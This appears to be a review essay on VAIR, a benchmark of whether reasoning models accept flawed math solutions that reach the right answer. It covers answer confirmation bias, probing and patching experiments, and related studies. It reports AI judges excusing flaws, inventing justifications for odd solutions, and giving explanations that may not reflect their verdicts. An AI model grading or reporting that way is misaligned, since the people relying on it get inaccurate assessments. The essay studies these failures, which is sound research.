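By this measure, people were about as good as GPT-5 at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, and worse than Claude Fable 5. GPT-5 accepted almost twice as many flawed solutions as people did, mainly because it was more lenient. The comparison is rough, because the models also graded the harder MATH items, and pooling the verdicts of people with different thresholds tends to lower d′. Still, leniency doesn't fully explain the models' weakness on VAIR, because d′ differs widely between o1 and Claude Fable 5.

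People graded solutions faster than they solved problems, especially when the solution was sound, but the models wrote more tokens to grade a VAIR solution than to solve a problem. Sun and colleagues take the extra tokens as a sign that the models found the grading difficult. The extra tokens also count against the simplest version of the shortcut, in which a model solves the problem, sees that the answers match and stops, because that should take few more tokens than solving.

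### Are people built to judge arguments?

Sun and colleagues designed their comparison around a theory of why people reason. In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) argue that reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments, and only secondarily for improving one's own beliefs. A speaker trying to persuade others looks for arguments on one side and can start with weak ones, since listeners will object if they aren't convinced. Listeners risk being misled, so they need "epistemic vigilance", which includes deciding how far to trust a speaker and checking whether a claim fits their existing beliefs. On this account, people should be biased and lazy when they produce arguments but careful when they evaluate other people's.

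In the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. About 10% get it right alone, but groups reach about 80%. Mercier and Sperber point to transcripts in which most people change their minds only after someone has shown them why their first answer is wrong.

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) tests this more directly. Participants answered five logic problems and wrote an argument for each answer. They then saw each problem again, with an answer and an argument attributed to another participant. For one problem, the researchers secretly presented the participant's own answer and argument as someone else's, and a different answer as the participant's own. About half noticed the swap, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. Of the rest, 56% rejected their own argument in one experiment and 58% in another.

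They were also somewhat selective, rejecting 66% of their arguments for invalid answers and 41% of those for valid answers in the first experiment, and 69% and 43% in the second. The difference is real but not large, with a d′ of about 0.6 to 0.7. Much of the effect was a general readiness to reject arguments, whether the answer was valid or not.

The participants in this experiment believed that they disagreed with the argument's conclusion, whereas a judge who has solved a VAIR problem agrees with the conclusion. Trouche and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who agreed with a conclusion accepted more arguments for it and were worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, a review of research on everyday arguments, describes many studies in which people rate arguments for their own views as better. This kind of vigilance should therefore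 be weakest on VAIR, and people did score lower there than on either control.

The participants' drop may have been so small because many of them never worked out the answer themselves, though the study didn't test this. They graded solutions faster than they solved problems, and they got about a fifth of the problems wrong when they tried to solve them. Participants without an answer of their own to compare would have had to rely on the steps.

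Other research is less favorable to human judges. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, reviews a study in which eight undergraduates initially judged short proofs no better than chance. In another study, six of thirteen mathematics students rejected a flawed proof, but only two of them did so for a legitimate mathematical reason. VAIR's scoring doesn't check whether the reason for a rejection is legitimate either. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, objects to the theory itself. He accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument but holds that people came to use it for reflection and for decisions with serious consequences. The human scores on VAIR don't depend on whether he is right.

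### Is a missing step a mistake?

Nearly every written solution leaves something out. Whether an omission is an error depends on what the reader can be expected to supply, and experts' judgments of this vary. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) showed nine mathematicians three proofs with parts left out. Most accepted them as a colleague's work but were more critical of the same text when they thought a student had written it. Three also said they would mark homework more strictly than an exam. The VAIR prompt presents each solution as a student's homework, which calls for a strict reading.

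Even strict readers disagree when they evaluate proofs. *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) found substantial disagreement among 109 research mathematicians about whether one calculus argument was a valid proof. In Moore's *Mathematics Professors’ Evaluation of Students’ Proofs* (2016), four professors marked seven student proofs, and their scores for at least four of the proofs differed by 3 or more points out of 10. But *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (Weber and Czocher, 2019) found strong agreement that typical proofs using standard methods are valid.

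One VAIR item with a missing step concerns a 60-mile bike trip. Henry stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far he rode between the stops. The solution calculates that 60 − 20 = 40 miles remained after the first stop, then gives the answer as 25 miles without showing that 40 − 15 = 25. DeepSeek R1 identified the omission, called it minor and gave full marks.

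Sun and colleagues define an invalid step as one that follows from neither the earlier steps nor the premises of the question. But 25 does follow, because it is the 40 miles already calculated minus the 15 miles in the question. By their definition, this solution is incomplete rather than invalid. Teachers could reasonably disagree about whether to take off a point for it.

In one of the shuffled items, Jake watches a 52-hour show over five days. The solution begins with 22 + 11 = 33 hours from Monday to Thursday, before explaining where the 22 or the 11 comes from. The missing calculations appear later, and all of them are correct. GPT-5.4 described the order as not ideal but found no real logical flaw, and gave the solution a 3. Its view of the logic is defensible, since a reader can reorder the lines into a sound solution, but the grade is wrong because the prompt contains a shuffled solution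 with a grade of 1.

### The toy cars

In one example, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the question is how many trucks he has. A circular solution asserts that the answer is 20, citing a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and a "Law of Categorical Consistency", neither of which exists. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, writing that the student's explanation was equivalent to t + 2t = 60 and that the odd terminology did no harm.

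The paper presents this as forced rationalisation, in which a judge notices something strange and invents a justification for it. The model that labelled Astra's reasoning objected that the student had never written such an equation. The text doesn't state the equation in symbols, but it does say that 20 is the only integer that makes 60 when added to its double. Astra's equation is a fair translation of that sentence.

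The sentence is also more than a circular argument. If 20 and its double make 60, then 20 meets both conditions in the question, and checking a proposed number against the conditions is a legitimate way to solve an equation. But the text doesn't show how to find 20 or why no other number would work. Its last paragraph argues only that with any other number of trucks, this would not be the collection described. The marking scheme would support a deduction for these omissions, and a score of 2 would have counted as catching the flaw. Astra graded too generously, but the reasoning it praised was in the text.

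Other circular items are probably clearer. In one of the examples that the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash to imitate, the justification for x = 4 as the solution to 3x − 5 = 7 is that this value is necessary to preserve "algebraic harmony". The example includes no check that 3 × 4 − 5 is 7.

### Which failures survive the objection

The missing-step results are affected most. People scored near chance on these items, possibly because they overlooked the gaps, or because about half of them noticed the gaps and found them acceptable. The researchers checked the labels themselves and report no independent check that could distinguish between these explanations. Low scores on missing steps are therefore weak evidence that a model can't recognise bad reasoning.

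Missing premises are the clearest case, since the solution uses information that isn't in the question and the prompt says to give such work a 0. The three open models in the table above still accepted between 27% and 37% of these solutions. But a matching answer doesn't explain these errors well, because the judge can't derive the answer from the question.

The disputed labels cannot explain all of the failure of OpenAI's o1, which accepted about 749 of the 1,001 solutions. Even if it accepted all 487 solutions whose labels are disputed, which are the shuffled ones and those with a missing step, it must also have accepted at least 262 of the other 514, or about half.

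GPT-5 accepted about 484 solutions. If we exclude only those with missing steps, it still accepted at least 256 of the remaining 773, or a third. If we also exclude the shuffled solutions, these two disputed groups could in principle account for all its errors, although GPT-5 would then have ignored an explicit example in the prompt.

The objection is even stronger for the two best models. Claude Fable 5 accepted about 166 solutions and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 211, while VAIR contains 228 solutions with a missing step. Since every model did poorly on that type, much of the remaining gap in these two models may be a disagreement about how much working a student has to show.

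## How a known answer overrides the check of the steps

The VAIR scores measure how often reasoning models accept flawed solutions with right answers. Sun and colleagues attribute much of this failure to answer confirmation bias, the tendency to accept a solution because its final answer matches the one the judge reached itself. They looked for this bias in what judges wrote before giving a verdict and in the internal activity of four open models, GPT-oss-20B and three sizes of Qwen3.

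### What judges write before the verdict

Sun and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 read each judge's chain of thought and assign two labels. The first is for the judge's workflow. In independent solving, the judge solves the problem itself and compares its answer with the student's. In step tracing, it goes through the student's solution line by line. The second label shows whether the judge missed the flaw, excused it or rejected the solution because of it.

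The solution "3 × 4 = 12. So 7 pencils are left" omits the 5 pencils that Ann gave away. An independent solver calculates 7, finds the same answer at the end of the solution and may not check the steps. A step tracer has to work out how 12 became 7, but it can still accept the gap, for instance by assuming that the student subtracted 5 mentally.

The judges solved the problem themselves for what the paper calls a substantial fraction of the VAIR solutions. More exact numbers come from 100 chains of thought that the researchers labelled by hand to check Haiku's labels.

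| Label | Assigned by hand | Haiku agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent solving | 38 | 29 |
| Step tracing | 62 | 44 |
| Missed the flaw | 23 | 18 |
| Excused the flaw | 12 | 9 |
| Rejected the solution | 65 | 48 |

The paper does not explain how the researchers chose these 100, so the proportions may not hold for the rest. Haiku agreed with the human labels 73% of the time on the workflow and 75% on the response to the flaw. The workflow agreement is modest for a choice between two options, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.45.

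Haiku's errors also favoured the hypothesis. It labelled 47 of the 100 cases as independent solving, compared with 38 in the hand labels, and it labelled 17 of the 65 rejections as misses or excuses. Its instructions may have contributed, because they defined an independent solver as one that confirms the answer and then "glosses over" the student's steps. A judge that solves the problem first and then checks every step carefully fits neither workflow.

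The paper's labels for missing a flaw and excusing it are blurred. It classifies GPT-5.4 as missing the flaw in Jake's shuffled solution, but GPT-5.4 recalculated every value and then called the order not ideal, which by the paper's definitions means it noticed the flaw and excused it. DeepSeek R1 traced the steps in Henry's bike trip and still excused the missing subtraction, so step tracing doesn't guarantee a stricter verdict.

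When the final answer was wrong, judges still often solved the problem independently, but Sun and colleagues report that the excuses disappeared. This is consistent with the bias but doesn't show that the judges checked the steps more carefully. A judge that has calculated 7 can reject a solution ending in 8 without checking any of its steps.

A chain of thought also may not reflect the computation that produced a verdict, and for the closed models Haiku had only the developers' summaries. The researchers therefore studied the open models, whose internal activity they could record and change.

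### Reading validity from a model's activations

A language model passes each token of its input through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers also known as activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that someone trains on these numbers, leaving the model itself unchanged. If h is the hidden state, the probe calculates:

P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

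Here w·h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by a weight, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights and the constant to bring the output close to 1 for sound solutions and close to 0 for flawed ones. If the probe then works on new solutions, the hidden state contains information that separates the two kinds. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that this is true whether or not the model uses that information.

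Sun and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token of each solution, just before the judge began to write. They sorted the solutions into three groups.

| Group | Solution | Model's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Sound | Valid |
| B | Flawed, right answer | Valid |
| C | Flawed, right answer | Invalid |

The researchers trained the probe on groups A and C, where the model's verdict was correct. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe correctly classified about 89% of new solutions from these groups at layer 18. Its accuracy fell below 50% on group B, which contains the solutions that fooled the model. They conclude that a right answer can corrupt the model's representation of invalid reasoning.

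The grouping allows a simpler explanation. In groups A and C, a solution is sound exactly when the model accepts it, so a probe could do well by predicting the model's verdict instead of the soundness of the reasoning. In group B the model's verdict is always wrong, so a probe that predicted every verdict would score 0%. We would therefore expect a probe that had partly learned to predict verdicts to score below chance there.

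The groups also contain different flaws. At GPT-oss-20B's rejection rates, about three quarters of group C would be circular arguments and missing premises, and about three quarters of group B would be shuffled or missing steps. The probe may have learned to recognise the inflated academic prose of the circular arguments, which would not help it with a scrambled calculation. When the researchers retrained the probe on random labels, its accuracy dropped to chance. This shows that the original probe wasn't fitting noise, but it doesn't rule out that the probe relied on style.

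They also trained a probe on all three groups. For GPT-oss-20B, it stayed near chance on group B, which they take to mean that no linear probe can separate these solutions from sound ones. But their results by type of flaw conflict with that interpretation. The table gives the share of flawed solutions that each model rejected, followed by the share that a probe trained on all three groups identified as invalid.

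| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular argument | 94% / 97% | 88% / 96% | 100% / 98% |
| Missing premise | 68% / 66% | 63% / 68% | 73% / 78% |
| Missing step | 41% / 57% | 14% / 66% | 38% / 70% |
| Shuffled steps | 23% / 84% | 17% / 84% | 50% / 93% |

GPT-oss-20B rejected 23% of the shuffled solutions, while the probe identified 84%. Even if the probe caught every solution the model rejected, it must also have caught about four fifths of those the model accepted. So the hidden states contained a sign that something was wrong with these solutions, but the model's verdicts usually didn't reflect it.

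The table doesn't show how often the probe called sound solutions invalid. Detecting that lines are out of order is also easier than deciding that this makes a solution invalid.

For missing premises, the probe did about as well as the verdicts. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that the model failed to detect the flaw, which is plausible but unproven. A linear probe can also fail because the information is in the hidden state in a form that a weighted sum can't extract, or because it is at a different token.

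A successful probe also doesn't show that the model can act on the information. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) describes an experiment on computer code in which decodability reached 98.6% but the quality of the generated output was zero.

The researchers also tracked the probe's output at ten evenly spaced points in the judge's reasoning. For GPT-oss-20B, the estimated probability of "valid" stayed near 1 for group A and near 0 for group C. For group B, it began around 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict. A rise was expected, because the model accepted every solution in group B and the probe's output would have to rise if it detects a forming verdict. The starting value is more informative because, on average, the model leaned neither way at first, then wrote reasoning that ended in acceptance instead of exposing the flaw.

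### Replacing the right answer inside the model

Probes show only correlations. To test whether the answer influences the verdict, Sun and colleagues used activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. They took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and copied each one with the final number raised by one, so the pencil solution would end in 8 instead of 7. They ran the model on the copy and saved the hidden states at the answer. Then they ran it on the original and replaced the hidden states at the answer with the saved ones, leaving the steps unchanged.

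The table shows how often the verdict flipped from "correct" to "incorrect". For comparison, the researchers also simply typed the wrong answer into the solution.

| Model | Wrong answer typed in | All layers patched | One layer patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

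Patching every layer is nearly the same as typing in the wrong answer, because the answer affects the rest of the run only through these hidden states. Patching one layer is a more specific test. Changing the answer's hidden state only at the layer where the probe was most accurate was enough to flip 14% to 47% of the verdicts.

These results prove that verdicts depend on the answer, but not that the models would have found the flaw without the right answer present. A wrong answer is itself a good reason to reject a solution, so a model can reject one without finding the flaw.

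In one published example, GPT-oss-20B had accepted an empty argument for the simplified form of an algebraic expression. After the patch changed 21a⁵ to 22a⁵, the model calculated the correct coefficient and rejected the solution because the student's was different. The quoted reasoning never mentions the empty argument, yet the paper counts this as strict rejection, its category for judges that identify the flaw. The sharp rise in strict rejections after patching must therefore include some judges that found only the wrong number.

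The reported patching covers only flawed solutions. Applying the same patch to sound solutions would help settle the matter. If a wrong answer flipped the verdicts on those just as often, we could not use the flips to judge how well the models read the steps.

Many verdicts also stayed the same after the patch. Qwen3-4B still accepted 48% of the solutions when both the reasoning and the answer were wrong, so a matching answer can't fully explain its leniency. The flip rates were broadly similar for all four types of flaw, with no statistically significant differences.

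*RouteVerify* (2026) gives another reason for caution about patching, which can change a model's judgement of a step without transferring any information about correctness. The paper studies mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks. Probes could distinguish correct steps from wrong ones by the routes their tokens took, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Replacing one step's routes with another's changed the model's judgement of the first step, but the change rarely depended on whether the other step was correct.

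### Giving the judge a false answer key

Another way to test the influence of the answer is to keep the solution the same and change which answer the judge treats as correct. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, did this with 237 solutions to hard physics questions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of these, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer and 24 had a right answer despite a false step. The models made these errors themselves while solving the questions.

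Eight judges had to say whether each solution contained an error and, if so, where the first error was. Giving them the true answer raised their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions, from 64% to 80%. The share of solutions with wrong answers that they flagged rose by 30 percentage points. For the 24 flawed solutions with right answers, the share fell by 8 points, a change small enough to be chance. Knowing the true answer helped the judges catch wrong answers, but there was no sign that it made them better at checking reasoning.

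Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the judges false answer keys. When the key matched a solution's wrong answer, the share of solutions the judges flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true key and 39 points lower than with no key, even though the prompt had warned them that a correct final answer does not guarantee sound reasoning. Here the matching answer suppressed objections the judges would otherwise have made, though some of those objections may have rested on the judge's own answer to the problem rather than on a close reading of the steps.

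When the answer key contradicted a sound solution, flagging rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judge placed the error in an intermediate step, although the steps were correct. The patching results need the same caution, because a judge that treats the answer as wrong may fault a sound step. Even a rejection that names a particular step therefore doesn't prove that the judge found a real flaw there.

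The prompt described the answer key as known to be correct, and a judge may defer more to such a key than to its own calculation. The experiment therefore isn't a direct test of answer confirmation bias. The result for the 24 flawed solutions with right answers is also tentative, because the lead author had to settle the labels of 16 of them.

### Calculating a sum without using it

A model can also have the right answer available and fail to use it. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tested four small models (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters) on word problems that require adding two single-digit numbers. Each model read a problem and a solution, then completed a sentence saying whether the solution was valid.

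Some solutions contained one error, such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples". The researchers paired each with an error-free version and counted a pair only if the model judged both correctly. Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged about 60% of the pairs correctly, and the other three models judged 86% to 99% correctly. When the same error appeared twice, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", all four models had great difficulty, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B's score fell to 12%. Yet every model got every sum right when it calculated the result itself.

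To find which components produced the verdicts, Bertolazzi and colleagues used a faster approximation of patching that estimates the effect of each connection between components. Fewer than 0.1% of the connections were enough to reproduce the verdicts. Many of these connections involved attention heads, which carry information from one token to another.

Certain attention heads in the lower and middle layers, which the researchers call consistency heads, responded strongly when the digits of the calculated result matched those of the final answer. They respond the same way whether both numbers are 16 or both are 13, so they detect whether the numbers match, not whether the sum is right. Patching only six of these heads was enough to control whether Qwen-2.5-1.5B detected the repeated error.

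The model seems to compute the correct sum too late for this check. A linear probe could decode the sum only from the higher layers, but the model compares the digits in the middle ones. When the researchers added the hidden state from layer 22 to the one at layer 1, Qwen-2.5-1.5B's accuracy on repeated errors rose by around 81 percentage points. The model could therefore use the correct sum once it was available early enough.

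This mechanism probably explains little about how reasoning models fail on VAIR. The small models had to give their verdict immediately, but a reasoning model can write "5 + 8 = 13" first. It then processes those tokens from the first layer up, which has much the same effect as adding the late hidden state to an early layer. The VAIR judges had the right answer and relied on it too much. Bertolazzi and colleagues also caution that they tested only small models on simple addition, and that their approximation may miss relevant components.

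### Do a judge's stated reasons drive its verdict?

Readers usually assume that a judge's explanation gives the reasons for its verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as judges, and tested whether their verdicts and explanations respond to things that should not matter. In most experiments, a judge compared two summaries of the same document, each a paraphrase of the other. The researchers changed only the labels, which attributed each summary to a language model or to older summarising software.

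In the simplest format, the judges first saw swapped labels and then the true ones. They changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases, although the summaries stayed the same. They may have changed some verdicts just because they were asked twice, which the study did not test separately.

The evidence that judges follow the labels is also mixed. A judge that followed labels should do so whether they were true or swapped. Compared with unlabelled summaries, true labels moved verdicts only in the direction the labels favoured, but swapped labels produced almost no such movement.

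The explanations changed even when the verdict did not. Tapwal and colleagues report an average difference of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they describe as substantial rewriting. But by their formula, scores this high would mean that the explanations were close to opposite in meaning, which is unlikely for two defences of the same verdict. The rewriting may be real, but its reported size is doubtful. Explanations from Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B echoed the labels fairly often, while those from the other three models rarely did.

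In this format, the judge had to write its verdict before its explanation. A model writes text in order, so the stated reasons can't have influenced the verdict. The VAIR judges wrote their reasoning first, so it could have influenced their verdicts.

Tapwal and colleagues also tried a format in which the judge first had to write notes on each summary, with quotations, and then score the summaries using only those notes. With this format, only 5% to 22% of verdicts changed after the labels were corrected, partly because the judges had fewer arbitrary preferences to revise. Without labels, they called 82% to 94% of the equivalent pairs equal, while judges using the simplest format almost never did. When judges were told which criteria to consider but didn't have to record evidence first, 76% to 82% of verdicts still changed.

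The study covers only summaries and gives no confidence intervals. It also lacks the direct test, which would be to edit a judge's reasons and see whether the verdict changes. Its results fit those of *The Silent Judge* (2025), in which two judges were more likely to choose an answer labelled "New".

Outside cues can still change a judge's verdict even when it records the evidence. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge that could inspect a database confirmed that all 200 rows had been moved and gave the work a score of 0.99. Another judge received a false note from a supposed expert, confirmed the same 200 rows, and failed the work with a score of 0.70.

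## Competing explanations: answer-based training, fluency, belief, repair and agreement

Answer confirmation bias doesn't explain how models came to rely on a matching answer, or why GPT-oss-20B rejected 94% of circular arguments but only 23% of shuffled solutions. Several underlying causes are possible, and more than one may contribute, but they would produce different errors.

### Training that rewards only the answer

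Sun and colleagues interpret the gap as a result of outcome-based training, which rewards models for reaching right answers and not for checking steps. If they are right, this training should make models better at solving problems but no better, or even worse, at judging reasoning. They acknowledge that they did not test this.

West et al. and Li et al. reported gaps in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023, before reasoning models existed, so outcome-based training can't be the only cause, though it could still have widened the gap.

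Some studies have compared how well models judge solutions before and after such training. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems, rewarding only correct final answers. They trained separate copies to judge their own solutions instead. All versions then judged another model's solutions, and the table shows how often they were right.

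| Model | Before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to solve problems barely changed how well the smallest model judged answers, made the middle one worse at it, and helped the largest almost as much as training to judge did. This supports only a modest version of the explanation, in which practice at solving doesn't reliably teach judging. The models had to judge only whether the answer was correct, so the results are weak evidence of how well they checked the steps.

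*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) covers more kinds of training. The researchers took one Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning to train separate copies on five kinds of task, plus one copy on all five together. Each copy then judged its own solutions, seeing either only the final answer or the full chain of thought. These are the average scores on four benchmarks:

| Reinforcement learning on | Judging from the answer | Judging from the full reasoning |
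|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| Mathematics | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| Coding | 73.9 | 77.5 |
| Science | 75.4 | 83.2 |
| Following instructions | 77.4 | 79.0 |
| Using software tools | 77.1 | 91.1 |
| All five together | 73.9 | 58.1 |

Better solvers tended to judge better when they saw only the answer (correlation 0.63) and worse when they saw the full reasoning (−0.53). We would expect this pattern if rewarding correct final answers weakens the checking of steps.

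The scores on individual benchmarks fit less well. After mathematics training, the model was slightly better at judging mathematics when it saw the full reasoning, scoring 93.8 instead of 91.8. The average fell mainly because the score on science questions dropped from 73.4 to 56.2. The copy trained on everything scored only 27.5 when judging its replies to instruction-following tasks, although 93.5% of those replies were correct. If the score is the share of correct verdicts, this copy must have rejected at least 70% of its own correct replies, which is the opposite of accepting bad reasoning.

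Training models to use software tools also relied on automatically checked rewards, but it improved judging from the full reasoning on all four benchmarks. The researchers suggest using tools forces a model to keep checking intermediate results. If so, the effect of rewarding outcomes depends on what a model must do to earn the reward.

Reinforcement learning may also move the acceptance threshold. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025), it lowered the false negative rate and raised the false positive rate when very small models checked their own multiplication.

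Other evidence suggests that reasoning models are better judges than ordinary ones. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, asked models to find the first wrong step in solutions to five kinds of puzzle. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B averaged 65% and the ordinary version 47%. The two versions may differ in more than outcome-based training, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that learning to reason generally makes models worse judges.

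The newer models in the VAIR study accepted fewer flawed solutions than o1. Sun and colleagues suggest that some developers may already have found ways to improve judging. Developers don't publish enough about their training to show whether any such improvement came despite outcome rewards or partly because of them.

### Text that reads well

Language models first learn by predicting text. If polished explanations in that text are more often right than clumsy ones, a model could learn to treat good writing as evidence of good reasoning. It would then be more likely to accept flawed explanations that are well written and to reject sound ones that are badly written.

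The VAIR results mostly contradict this. Judges rejected most of the circular arguments despite their confident academic style, and accepted many of the shuffled solutions, which are much harder to follow. But an ornate style isn't the same as a fluent one. A judge may be more likely to reject an argument that cites an invented "Law of Categorical Consistency" than one written in plain, confident prose.

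Wording affects how models check their own work. von Recum and colleagues interrupted reasoning models partway through a problem and had another model rewrite their chain of thought while keeping its content. Normally, about 15% of the sentences in a chain expressed doubt, for example with "wait" or "let me check". The share was about 7% in the rewritten text and about 8% after the original models resumed. Rewriting also lowered final accuracy more consistently than any other change in the study, including inserting false statements.

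A confident style may therefore make a model less likely to look for errors. But these models were solving problems, not judging someone else's reasoning. The rewriting may have removed useful reminders to check as well as changing the tone.

To separate fluency from validity, researchers would need sound and flawed versions of the same rationale, each written in both polished and clumsy prose, all with the same final answer. VAIR has no ornate sound solutions to compare with the ornate circular ones. It does have a style-matched control, but the flawed solutions in that control end in wrong answers, which a judge can detect without reading the steps.

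### A believable conclusion

People often judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. Psychologists usually study this belief bias with syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Here is a valid one with an unbelievable conclusion:

> All birds are fish. All sparrows are birds. Therefore, all sparrows are fish.

The first premise is false, but if both premises were true, the conclusion would have to be true as well. The next syllogism is invalid, although its conclusion is true:

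> All roses are plants. Some plants are red. Therefore, some roses are red.

The red plants in the second premise might all be tulips. Replacing "red" with "cacti" makes the error easier to see, because the same form of argument then leads to the conclusion that some roses are cacti.

In an experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), participants accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. They also rejected some valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, but this effect was weaker.

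Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, found a similar pattern in models, including GPT-3.5 and several from Google. A content effect occurs when an argument's subject matter influences a judgement that should depend only on the argument's logic. People and all the models judged syllogisms more accurately when logic and belief supported the same answer. On the much simpler task of working out what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, content had no significant effect on accuracy.

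When the researchers replaced the subject matter with nonsense words, people and models had a slight bias toward calling the arguments valid. This is further evidence against a simple fluency explanation, since sentences about made-up things are unlikely text.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten newer models on syllogisms from a set of 1,280. Their measure of the content effect is:

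CE = ½ × [(accuracy on valid, believable − accuracy on valid, unbelievable) + (accuracy on invalid, unbelievable − accuracy on invalid, believable)]

A score of 0 means belief makes no difference on average, and 1 means belief fully determines the verdict. The table shows the accuracy of two models when they answered immediately and when they reasoned first.

| Syllogisms | Qwen2.5-32B, immediate | Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning | Qwen3-14B, immediate | Qwen3-14B, reasoning |
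|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100.0% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, believable | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.0% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.096 | 0.213 | 0.014 |

Reasoning before answering removed most of the belief bias, and the reduction across the ten models was significant. This is a serious problem for belief bias as a general explanation, because the VAIR judges reasoned at length and still accepted many flawed solutions. Qwen3-14B's bias also mainly led it to reject valid arguments, not to accept invalid ones. Even when it answered immediately, it accepted only 9% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but it rejected 39% of the valid ones with unbelievable conclusions.

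The same study suggests that the bias comes from models representing validity and truth in similar ways. Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged a model's hidden states for arguments it called valid and subtracted the average for those it called invalid. They did the same for statements it called true and false. The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Adding the "true" direction to the hidden states could make a model call an invalid argument valid. But the directions were similar whether or not the models reasoned first, so this similarity doesn't have to produce a large bias.

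SemEval-2026 Task 11, a competition that continued this work, rewards systems for high accuracy and a low content effect (*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, 2026). *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) substantially reduced the effect by replacing an argument's content with its abstract structure. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) found a large effect in the small model Qwen3-4B, but warns that the competition's score can penalise accurate systems too heavily because the sample is small.

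*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that current models judge logical form well but have trouble judging whether a conclusion is believable, which differs from the human-like pattern found in other recent work.

Belief bias could help explain why a judge accepts the claim that smokers benefit from coffee. But general knowledge doesn't make most VAIR answers more believable than the alternatives. For example, a judge has no reason to believe that Ann has 7 pencils left rather than 8 until it solves the problem or reads the solution. In such cases, belief bias is hard to distinguish from answer confirmation bias.

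### Filling gaps without noticing

A model that is good at solving problems may repair a flawed solution as it reads, for example by supplying a missing step, and then judge the repaired version instead of the original. If so, judges should accept flaws that are easy to repair, such as missing or shuffled steps, and reject those that are hard to repair, such as circular arguments. VAIR shows roughly this pattern.

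Models can repair reasoning while solving a problem. Von Recum and colleagues took problems that all nine of their reasoning models had solved and interrupted each chain of thought at one of five points. They then made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or unrelated text. Each model continued its own altered chain eight times, and counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight attempts reached the right answer. The models were almost always robust, although the smallest one did worse. The two strongest stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps, separated by some of the model's own reasoning.

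In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a school-level word problem and asked them to finish it. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost when the researchers altered that beginning. Each figure for a single model comes from 100 problems, so small changes may be noise.

| Change | Average of 13 | Ministral 3B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5.2 |
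|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | −18 | −58 | −25 | −7 |
| Different units | −9 | −33 | −20 | −8 |
| Skipped steps | −2 | −15 | 0 | 0 |
| Irrelevant additions | 0 | −6 | −4 | 0 |

Most models filled in skipped steps with no loss of accuracy. Wrong arithmetic reduced accuracy much more, especially in small models. In one problem, GPT-4o mini received "42 + 14 = 54", continued from 54 and answered 27 buttons instead of 28.

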